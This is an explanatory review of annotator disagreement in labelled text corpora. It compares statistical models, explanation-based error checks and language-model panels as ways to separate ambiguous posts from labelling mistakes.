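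We can't infer the share of ambiguous posts from the share of contested ones. If we simplify HateXplain's three labels to two, a corpus would have roughly the same contested rate as HateXplain (48.7%) whether 45% of its posts divided readers 50/50 and the rest 90/10, or every post divided readers 80/20 and none divided them evenly.

Collecting many votes can even make the simple count of contested posts less useful. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) describes the Phrase Detectives corpus, in which players of an online game decide what pronouns and other phrases in a document refer to. The phrases received about 20 judgments each, and 64.3% of them drew more than one interpretation, but only about 10% were genuinely ambiguous. Even careful players could produce this difference. If each player misjudged one phrase in twenty, 20 judgments would contain at least one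 mistake 64% of the time.

### Whether more votes dissolve the split

If disagreement comes from random mistakes, the votes on an item should cluster around one answer as more people vote. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

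For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two curves to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape they expected if people were making random errors around one true answer, and the other could have several peaks. They then checked which curve better predicted the ten ratings, so a second peak only helped if it also appeared in other people's ratings.

One peak was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. For 20%, a second peak carried more than a fifth of the weight, and these second peaks generally helped to predict the unseen ratings. In one of these pairs, the judgment depended on whether swatting has to be forceful. The 20% figure is approximate because two overlapping bell curves can also fit a single lopsided peak, which is likely when ratings pile up at one end of a slider.

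Votes can also split evenly when the ratings have a single peak. To compare the ratings with ordinary labels, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided the slider into three equal parts, at −16.7 and 16.7. If ratings cluster around 17, about half fall in "neutral" and half in "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), although the annotators nearly agree about how likely the second sentence is. Sentiment labels have the same problem when a post is slightly negative, and the votes alone can't distinguish that post from one with two opposite readings.

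In a second experiment, with Wikipedia text, annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they saw only two words, 0.41 when they saw two sentences and 0.56 when the first sentence came with its whole paragraph. When annotators saw only the words, they mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some thought the text ruled picnicking out. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could raise the variance. But tiredness should scatter the ratings without creating a second peak, and the advantage of the several-peaked curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs.

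ChaosNLI collected 100 votes on each of about 3,000 inference items that had split earlier annotators. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *VariErr NLI* that most of the items stayed split. One got 72 votes for entailment, 25 for neutral and 3 for contradiction. A hundred votes measure that split well, but they don't show whether the 25 people who chose neutral had a defensible reading or had misread the sentences.

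### Asking the same person twice

Showing annotators some posts again is one way to find out how much of the disagreement is unstable. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) had 83 annotators label more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets got a second label, from either the same annotator or a different one. The table compares annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other for four of the languages, a set of English tweets about the stock market, and the Spanish tweets. Krippendorff's alpha here gives extra weight to confusing positive with negative.

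| Tweets | Annotator changed own label | Two annotators differed | Alpha, same annotator | Alpha, different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.8% | 32.5% | 0.739 | 0.613 |
| Polish | 18.9% | 38.6% | 0.757 | 0.571 |
| Bulgarian | 20.9% | 49.0% | 0.719 | 0.367 |
| German | 18.6% | 50.3% | 0.666 | 0.344 |
| Stock market | 7.1% | 25.1% | 0.815 | 0.438 |
| Spanish | 42.4% | 54.9% | 0.245 | 0.121 |

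If annotators all had the same tendencies and differed only by chance, they would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. In the English data, they disagreed with themselves about two thirds as often as with each other, so indecision and mistakes could account for much of the disagreement. For the stock market tweets, the ratio was just over a quarter. Those annotators were individually very consistent but often disagreed with each other, perhaps because they had different ideas of what counts as good news for a share price.

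These comparisons are rough because the two rates were calculated from different tweets, and because annotators who remember their first label tend to repeat it. This makes annotators look more consistent than they are, and so exaggerates the lasting differences between them.

Mozetič and colleagues mainly use self-agreement to find poor annotators. One person had labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, and on the 40,116 that this person labelled twice, alpha was only 0.244. Differences in perspective between annotators can't explain this low score, because the same person gave both labels. As a rule of thumb, they recommend an alpha above 0.6 for self-agreement and above 0.4 for agreement between annotators. They also treat agreement between annotators as a rough limit on how well a classifier can do.

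The German tweets suggest a different problem. The two annotators who labelled over 90% of them may have drawn the borders of "neutral" in different places. Their self-agreement was 0.590 and 0.760. If they agreed on the right answers and differed only through independent slips, classical measurement theory would predict an alpha between them of about 0.67, the square root of 0.590 × 0.760. The alpha for the German set was 0.344. Mozetič and colleagues attribute this to annotation quality, and one annotator was clearly less reliable, but slips alone don't easily explain so large a gap.

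Self-agreement is most useful as an average over many posts. When one annotator changes one label, we can't tell whether they were careless the first time or could see both readings all along.

### A model with one true label per post

We can estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to the votes of reliable annotators. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addressed errors in patient records. Their model assumes that every item has one true, unobserved label and that each annotator has fixed error rates. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the model as naive Bayes, meaning that once we know the true label, one annotator's answer gives no further information about another's.

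The method alternates between estimating each annotator's error rates from the current guesses about the true labels and using those error rates to update the guesses. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the probability that a post's true label is k is proportional to πₖ, the share of posts with that label, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the answer they gave if k were the true label.

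Here is an invented example. Four annotators, A to D, label 20 posts as offensive or not. They agree on 15 posts and split evenly on four, always with A and B on one side and C and D on the other. On the remaining post, D alone votes "not offensive". The method can start from the vote shares:

| Posts | A | B | C | D | Starting probability of "offensive" | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
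| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1 |

The starting probabilities add up to 9.75 offensive posts and 10.25 inoffensive ones, and these totals are used to estimate each annotator's error rates. A and B voted "offensive" on all 9.75 offensive posts, so they missed none, but they also voted "offensive" on 2.25 of the inoffensive posts, a false alarm rate of 22%. C missed 2 of the offensive posts (21%) and D missed 2.75 (28%). C wrongly voted "offensive" on 2% of the inoffensive posts, and D on none.

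For each of the four evenly split posts, the weight for "offensive" is 0.4875 × 1 × 1 × 0.205 × 0.282 = 0.028, and the weight for "not offensive" is 0.5125 × 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.976 × 1 = 0.024. The updated probability that the post is offensive is therefore 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.024) = 0.54.

These four posts now lean towards "offensive", so C and D seem to have missed more offensive posts, and their votes against that label count for less. Repeating both steps raises the probability that the posts are offensive from 0.54 to 0.66, 0.82, 0.95 and 0.997, after which it approaches 1. In the final estimates, A and B never make mistakes, C misses a third of offensive posts and D misses five twelfths.

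The annotators split 2–2 on each of the four posts, but D's single dissent on another post was enough to give all four near-certain "offensive" labels. If A had dissented there instead of D, the same procedure would have labelled all four "not offensive". The method cannot represent a post with two defensible labels, so it treats a repeated split as annotator error, and any small difference between the annotators can determine which of them it treats as wrong.

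*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a similar result on real data that annotators had labelled safe or unsafe. The method estimated that annotators recognised truly unsafe items 78–83% of the time but truly safe ones only 50–61% of the time, which is close to guessing. It then put most of the probability on "unsafe". The paper's interpretation is that the model treated legitimate "safe" votes as incompetence. The error rates alone can't show whether those votes were legitimate or incompetent, because the model doesn't allow for legitimate disagreement.

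### Adding difficulty to the model

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every item with the same true label. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) relaxed this assumption with GLAD, a model that gives each annotator a skill α and each item an ease β. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, 73% of the time when it is 0.5, and half the time when it is 0.

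GLAD handles an even split more cautiously. If both labels are equally common, each vote shifts a label's log-odds by αβ, where α is the annotator's skill and β is how easy the post is. Suppose two annotators with a skill of 2 vote "offensive" and two with a skill of 1 vote "not offensive". The probability that the post is offensive is 88% if its β is 1, but only 62% if its β is 0.25. If all four annotators have the same skill, the probability stays at 50%, and the best explanation for the split is that the post is extremely hard.

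This can work well when there really is a right answer. Whitehill and colleagues had 20 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether smiles in 160 photos were genuine, which depends on a muscle around the eye. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photos, compared with 72% for the majority vote. In a simulation where half the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. (The paper gives 25 good annotators for every bad one, but the majority would then almost never have been wrong, so the ratio was probably the reverse.)

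In GLAD, Whitehill and colleagues call an item with a β of 0 "very ambiguous", meaning that it has a true label but even the best annotator can only guess at it. That describes a blurred photograph, or a tweet whose writer alone knows whether it was sarcastic, but not a post with two defensible labels, such as one that half its readers confidently find offensive and the other half confidently find harmless. Both kinds of item would get a low β, because each annotator votes only once per item. If annotators labelled the items again, they would probably waver over the photograph and repeat their first answer about the post. Later versions, such as the one in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), allow for guessing and for items that separate good annotators from bad ones especially well, but they keep one true category per item.

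*NUTMEG* (2025) drops that assumption and lets different groups of annotators have different true labels for the same item. The tests used simulated sets of 500 items, some of them divisive, with annotators who ignored their group's label at varying rates. In the example above, if A and B belonged to one group and C and D to another, such a model could give the four split posts two labels each and still treat D's lone dissent as an error. This only helps when the disagreement is between groups, so it wouldn't separate ambiguity from error on a post that leaves every reader undecided.

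### Asking annotators to explain themselves

Annotators can supply information that no model can recover from the votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked three master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author to label 500 inference items from ChaosNLI, which were again pairs of sentences, not social media posts. Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total.

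At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments in total. A label counts as an error if every annotator who chose it rejected their own explanation for it. If at least one accepted their own explanation, the label remains valid, so an item can have several valid labels.

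In one item, the first sentence says that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity "despite the Jesuit presence in Asia", and the second says that the Jesuits helped convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, and one also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". The item has no such speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to another item. All four judges, including the person who wrote the explanation, rejected it.

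Another item shows a weakness in this definition of error. In the first sentence, newspaper inserts cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", then rejected this explanation in the second round, so the label counts as an error. Yet two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. An annotator who has just read three colleagues' explanations may have changed their mind rather than noticed a mistake.

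Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (88.6%). Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the team kept only those, and to 0.69 when it kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. These must include items where an annotator withdrew an explanation but the label kept other support, because only 129 of the 878 labels lost all support. Disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item, so at least a quarter of the items still had more than one.

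These judgments allow a direct test of whether unpopular labels are usually mistakes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. A lone vote is therefore a useful warning, but more than half of these suspicious labels were ones that somebody still defended a month later. The votes of the four trained annotators were better at finding errors than ChaosNLI's hundred crowd votes, which found 35 in the top 100. (The team also tried machine detection of mislabelled items.)

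Explanations can also reveal disagreement behind a unanimous vote. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted annotators' explanations for inference labels by type of reasoning. Agreement on reasoning type predicted how similar two annotators' explanations were better than agreement on the label did.

The method is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item. A corpus builder with tens of thousands of posts would have time to use it only on a sample.

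### Wrong by whose standard?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same 500 items to separate several sources of disagreement. They treat a label as a measurement that can go wrong because the item is difficult, the annotator has a lasting tendency such as strictness, or the annotator is briefly distracted. They also allow that annotators may have different but stable views of the right label.

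Their invented examples about offensive language show how these differ. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, they have different views. If neither can settle on a label for "Oh, that's just perfect", the remark itself is ambiguous. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly misses it has a lasting tendency to make errors, while someone who mislabels a remark once because they are tired has made a slip.

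Chew and colleagues fitted two statistical models that define error differently. The first assumes that each item has one shared answer, the label whose explanations received the most approval, and counts any other choice as an error. They coded an item as ambiguous if at least one annotator had accepted an explanation for each of two or more labels. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error (odds ratio 9.05, 95% confidence interval 7.31 to 11.20). With the model's baseline odds of 0.06, the probability of an error rises from about 6% to 35%, making an error about six times as likely. Chew and colleagues describe it as roughly nine times more likely, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

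In the second model, an annotation counts as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. Ambiguous items now had lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.68, 0.50 to 0.92). For a typical annotator, the chance of an error falls from about 8% on other items to 6% on ambiguous ones.

Both results can hold because they use different definitions of error. Suppose three annotators choose neutral, one chooses contradiction, and all four still defend their choices a month later. One of the four labels is wrong if an error is a label that differs from the shared answer, but none is wrong if an error is a label that its annotator later rejects. On a clear item, someone who picks contradiction by accident will probably reject it later, so that label is an error under both definitions. Ambiguous items therefore add many errors under the first definition without adding any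 under the second.

Both results follow partly from how Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity. An item counts as ambiguous when someone accepts a second label, and anyone who chose that label is then wrong against the shared answer. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations, and they present it as a description, not a cause. For the second result, an item counts as ambiguous if the only person who chose contradiction stands by it, but may count as clear if that person and everyone else reject it. Labels rejected by the people who chose them therefore tend to be on items coded as clear, which pushes the odds ratio below 1.

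A third model, of who accepted whose explanations, provides a further test. Chew and colleagues proposed that if annotators have their own truths, the differences between authors and between particular author–judge pairs should be much larger than the differences between items. If there is one shared truth, the differences between items should be the largest. The variance was 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between authors, but it was largest between judges (1.16), some of whom were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better, but by their own criterion the evidence is mixed. In four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own explanations, so a tendency to approve of one's own work could explain some of the variance between pairs.

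All of these figures come from four people judging inference sentences. Chew and colleagues expect individual truths to matter more for sentiment and toxicity, but they did not test this on social media posts. They point out that any corpus with several annotators allows a simpler analysis, which separates variation between posts from variation between annotators. Distinguishing a lasting difference of opinion from a slip also requires annotators to label some posts twice.

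## What disagreement among models reveals

Asking annotators for second labels or explanations is slow, so researchers also use models to find difficult posts. They can track how sure a model is of each gold label during training, look for posts where a model confidently contradicts the gold label, or compare several models to find posts where they disagree. Only the last method works without a gold label, so researchers can also use it on posts where no label won a majority of annotators.

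### Confidence during training

Classifiers usually go through their training data several times, in passes called epochs. After every epoch, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a model gave to each item's gold label. An item's confidence is the average of these probabilities, μ = Σpₑ / E for E epochs, and its variability is their standard deviation, σ = √(Σ(pₑ − μ)² / E). A data map plots confidence against variability for a whole dataset. Here are four invented posts:

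| Post | Probability of the gold label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct label | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Clear, wrong label | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Model keeps changing its answer | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Model settles on even odds | 0.50, 0.55, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues call items with high variability "ambiguous", meaning ambiguous to the model. A post can divide readers without being ambiguous in this sense, as the bottom row shows. If half of all similar posts have one gold label and half have the other, the best a model can do is predict 0.5 every time, which gives low variability. We should therefore expect confidence to be more useful than variability for finding posts that divide people.

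Swayamdipta and colleagues found this on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for the inference task described earlier. Annotators often disagreed on items with low confidence, and once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement.

Low confidence can also come from a wrong label. To test this, the team flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and retrained the model. Its confidence in the flipped labels dropped, and a simple classifier using only confidence could separate flipped items from clean ones perfectly. Using only variability, the classifier had an F1 score of 70%. The test was easy because the team had flipped only items that the model found easy.

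They then applied the classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items and about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI items. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample and judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande items and 76% of the flagged SNLI items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones. These figures count mislabelled and ambiguous items together, so they don't show that confidence can distinguish between the two.

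Models are often less confident about social media posts that annotators disagree on. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) made data maps for three corpora of offensive or hateful posts, including one whose makers had used classifier predictions to choose tweets. The correlation between a model's confidence and the share of annotators who agreed with the majority ranged from 0.37 to 0.45. Squaring these figures shows that agreement accounts for 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. The rest may have other causes, including wrong labels.

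Anand and colleagues also trained a model to predict each annotator's own label. On posts where the ordinary model had little confidence in the majority label, the new model was more confident in the minority votes than in the majority ones. Selecting posts this way partly explains the reversal, because another model given the same text would often have little confidence in the majority label too. Still, the result shows that the minority votes on these posts followed some pattern that a model could learn, which random mistakes would not.

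### One model against the gold label

Confident learning is a standard way to search for mislabelled items. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the rest, and rotate the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Each label's threshold is the average probability the model gives that label on items annotated with it. An item's probable label is the one with the highest probability among those that reach their thresholds. Items whose probable label differs from their gold label are suspected errors.

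Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "offensive" and 0.90 for "not offensive", because the model is generally surer about harmless posts. If the model gives the opposite label a probability of 0.75, a post labelled "not offensive" becomes a suspect but one labelled "offensive" does not, because the model usually gives harmless posts a higher probability of being "not offensive". A post with a probability of 0.50 for each label reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted.

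Like Dawid and Skene's model, the method assumes that every item has one true label, so it cannot represent ambiguous posts. If the model gives two labels for such a post equal probability, the method does not flag it. If the model favours the label that lost the vote, the method flags the post as a suspected error, although its gold label is defensible.

Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, have the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so both labels are right. Northcutt and colleagues sensibly present the estimate as a measure of how far the two categories overlap. Deleting all 645 pictures as errors would remove correctly labelled pictures because of a flaw in the list of categories.

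### Language models against the gold label

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used general-purpose language models instead of a trained classifier. Their four datasets label whether a generated text is factually consistent with its source text. None of the datasets is about social media. Most of their items should have a right answer, which makes labelling mistakes easier to find.

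The researchers gave four models (GPT-4, PaLM2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) four differently worded prompts each and averaged the 16 probabilities. The ensemble's answer was the label with the higher average, and that average was its confidence. When this answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers labelled the item without seeing either label, then discussed any differences. Their decision became the new gold label. When the ensemble's answer matched the original label, the researchers kept it.

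| Dataset | Task | Ensemble contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Each test sample had 160 items, so the percentages correspond to 182 cases where the ensemble contradicted the label. The label was wrong in 84 of them, slightly less than half. But when the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the contradicted labels were human errors. In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, the generated text reads "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was "inconsistent". The ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98.

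Larger ensembles found errors more reliably than smaller ones. The same trend with confidence appeared on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5. Nahum and colleagues looked for errors in its crowd ratings and treated its expert ratings as correct.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen consistent item above a randomly chosen inconsistent one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The study's headline rise of "up to 15%" is the relative increase in GPT-4's AUROC. GPT-4 moved from third place among nine models to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model fine-tuned on these datasets, fell from second to eighth, possibly because it had learned some of the original labelling mistakes.

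Part of the improvement follows from the design, because the experts only reconsidered labels that the ensemble had rejected. Every correction therefore raised the ensemble's accuracy, which went from 72% to 85% by the counts above. Errors that the ensemble shared with the original labels stayed in the data. GPT-4o was not part of the ensemble, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 83%, but similar models tend to reject the same labels, so the design may have favoured it too. Relabelling a random sample of the items where the ensemble agreed with the original labels would have shown how much the design affected the scores.

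Some of the 84 errors may also be ambiguous items. The two experts initially disagreed on about 54 of the 222 items they labelled (75.7% agreement), and still disagreed on about 15 after discussion (93.2% agreement). Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead experts to choose one of two reasonable answers. The study counts a changed label as an error in either case.

Nahum and colleagues also used the contradictions to clean training data. Deleting the items with high-confidence contradictions, or flipping their labels, improved a fine-tuned model by up to 4%, and flipping worked better than deleting. Deleting or flipping random items did not produce this gain. Flipping suits data with many plain mistakes, but on an ambiguous post it would replace one defensible label with another.

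### Models against each other

A contradiction can show that a label is doubtful, but not whether the post has one good answer or two. To find that out, researchers have looked at whether different models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and turned each study into a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the paper, and 13 language models labelled the texts using the same codebooks.

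The study used Gini impurity to measure how much the models disagreed. When 13 models vote, one dissenter gives a value of 0.14, two dissenters give 0.26 and a 7–6 split gives 0.50. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, the average was 0.075 for the 565 texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for the 135 texts on which they disagreed. On the other seven tasks, the average was 0.085 for texts on which the coders agreed and 0.239 for those on which they disagreed.

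The coders had also written the codebooks, so they ran several checks that the result didn't depend on their own reading. When models were given the original codebooks from three other studies, they again disagreed more on the texts that divided the coders. Two of those studies had published their original coders' votes. When those votes were used instead, the pattern held in one study and was in the same direction in the other (p = 0.057).

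Five specialists also labelled 20 texts from each of two of the 14 studies. Half were the texts on which the models disagreed least, and half were those on which they disagreed most. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. This is strong evidence that disagreement among models can indicate that a text is hard to label, though it covers only 40 texts.

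The 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study, showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Their average Gini impurity was 0.24 on the texts the models disagreed on least and 0.38 on the texts the models disagreed on most. The workers also agreed less with the three coders than the models did, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 against 0.33. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts that models disagree on, and reporting a range of possible results for those that stay unclear.

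*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) offers some support from another task, in which three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' majority answer was less accurate when one model disagreed with the other two, and least accurate when all three chose different labels. This shows that disagreement among models identifies hard cases, but a case can be hard for models without having two defensible labels.

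### The contested comments that models missed

The clearest negative result comes from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), which tested whether models could pick out contested YouTube comments. The dataset contains 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled that dialect's comments as sexist or not, and 34.1% of the comments were contested.

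They fine-tuned two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways: on majority labels, on the share of "sexist" votes, and on each annotator's own labels. They scored how contested a comment might be as s(1 − s), where s is the model's probability for "sexist"; the score is highest when s is 0.5. They also asked GPT-5.6 Terra either to predict how many of the three annotators would call the comment sexist or to imitate each annotator from eight examples, and averaged its answers over three runs.

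AUROC here is the chance that a contested comment gets a higher score than a unanimous one. It ranged from 0.580 to 0.672 for the fine-tuned models and from 0.536 to 0.620 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A baseline that used only word counts reached 0.586 to 0.600. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels raised AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 0.039. Some models found many contested comments, but only by flagging too many comments overall. On the Egyptian test set, one marked 56% of comments as contested when only 25% were.

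Yet the same models made far more mistakes on contested comments. The majority-trained models and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30–45% of them, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Models can make more mistakes on contested comments without being able to identify them, partly because a model can be confident and still disagree with a 2–1 majority, as the outvoted annotator may have been.

The other reason is that this gap in error rates is a weaker signal than it looks. For a yes/no signal such as "the model contradicted the gold label", AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates. Within each test set, that difference was between 9 and 28 points, which gives an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64. So errors are about as good at finding contested comments as the models' own uncertainty. Errors also can't be used to flag a new comment, because we can't tell whether a model's answer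 is wrong until somebody has labelled the comment.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with GoEmotions. Four language models each labelled the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment, at settings that allowed different amounts of randomness. The rank correlations between the entropy of each model's answers and the entropy of the raters' votes were between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

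Even these low correlations may be too high. Comments with either complete agreement or no shared label made up half of the sample but only a fifth of the corpus, and over-representing such extremes tends to raise a correlation. RoBERTa had probably also seen some of the comments in training, since the team drew its sample from the whole corpus. On the other hand, three to five raters choosing from 28 labels give a very rough measure of how much readers disagree, which would lower the correlation for any model.

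The models did best with emotions that writers tend to name. The correlation between how often raters chose a label and how often models did was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Recognising approval often depends on knowing what the writer is responding to, which a single Reddit comment may not show.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), by contrast, models could answer "hard to say" to questions about legal philosophy, and they were less certain on questions that divided the human annotators. Giving models a way to express doubt may therefore help. But GPT-5.6 Terra still did poorly on the Arabic comments, even though it could express doubt by answering that one or two of the three annotators would call a comment sexist.

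### Putting the results on one scale

The studies of political texts and Arabic comments report different statistics, so their conclusions may be less opposed than they seem. A tripled Gini impurity and an AUROC of 0.6 could describe rather similar performance, although the first sounds much better.

For a rough comparison, we can assume that the 13 models in the political study always either agreed completely or split as evenly as possible. Averages of 0.250 and 0.075 would then mean that the models split on half of the texts that divided the coders and on 15% of the others, giving an AUROC of about 0.68. Real votes also include smaller splits such as 11–2, which carry some information, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. That would be clearly better than GPT-5.6 Terra's result on the Arabic comments, but only slightly better than that of the best fine-tuned model there.

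In the same simplified case, the models would split on about 68 of the 135 texts that divided the coders, and on about 85 of the 565 that didn't. More than half of the texts sent for review would therefore be false alarms, meaning texts on which all three coders had agreed.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested repeated runs of a single model, which is closer to what the emotion study did. They ran seven models ten times on every text and recorded whether the label ever changed. For GPT-OSS-20B, it changed on 40.6% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11.2% of the others, which converts to an AUROC of about 0.65. The same conversion gives 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.53 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.50 to 0.52 for the other four models. Repeated runs therefore gave mostly weak results on political texts too, which resolves much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

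### Many models or one model many times

Running one model repeatedly on the same post measures how consistent its answers are. People can disagree about a post even when each is quite sure what it means, and if the model gives one of their readings every time, repeated runs won't reveal the others. Running several models can, provided that the models really differ.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that asking a model to imitate particular experts, using their writing and dissertations, produced little variation. Models from different companies varied much more than models from the same company, so the main study used six models from six companies. By this standard, the 13 models in the political study are less varied than 13 models from different companies would be, because seven of them come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

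Changing the prompt is another way to get varied answers from one model. Nakamura and colleagues wrote 64 versions of each prompt by adding or removing parts such as the definition of the topic. For six of seven models, the answers varied more across prompts when coders had disagreed about the text. The exception was Mistral-7B, whose answers were unstable whether or not the coders had agreed. Its instability seems to come from the model's weakness rather than from the texts, which is a good reason to leave weak models out of a panel.

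### Easy texts in the sample

The two samples also differ in how many easy cases they contain. The political texts were random samples, and in four of the 14 studies fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes". Many texts had nothing to do with the topic, so people and models could easily agree on "no". Even a measure that only separated relevant texts from irrelevant ones would find much of the disagreement.

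Bazaid and Zubiaga's sampling left out many of the easy cases. They chose videos about subjects such as marriage, divorce and women's work, then favoured comments that a language model had flagged as sexist. Flagged comments made up 42% of their sample, compared with 17% of everything they had collected. Contested comments are harder to find in this sample because even harmless comments are often about men and women.

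Surface features of the text don't seem to help much in predicting disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested six, including length, rare words, negation, hedging and unclear pronouns. Only length was clearly linked to disagreement among the coders, and none was clearly linked to disagreement among the models. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a particular coding rule applies to a passage, which general features can't capture.

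### Missing rules or different values

One of the political tasks was to identify emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. The codebook didn't settle whether routine thanks and compliments count, and the coders' agreement was no better than chance. When a codebook leaves a question like this open, different models may label the same passage differently, for the same reason people do.

Annotators of the Arabic comments had much more guidance, which listed eight types of sexism and five types of harmless comment, with examples of each. They labelled 98.3% of the hidden test comments correctly, and when they saw a comment again, they gave it the same label 93.4% of the time. Still, one Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. These two seem to have had different thresholds for sexism, which a model can't infer from the comment alone.

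Models can also disagree about comments that annotators agree on. GPT-5.6 Terra often labelled religious advice about modesty as sexist, while the fine-tuned models, which had learned from the annotators' labels, did not. Of 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called sexist and both fine-tuned models got right, 35 gave advice of this kind. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist, so a panel of these models would split on comments that the annotators had labelled unanimously.

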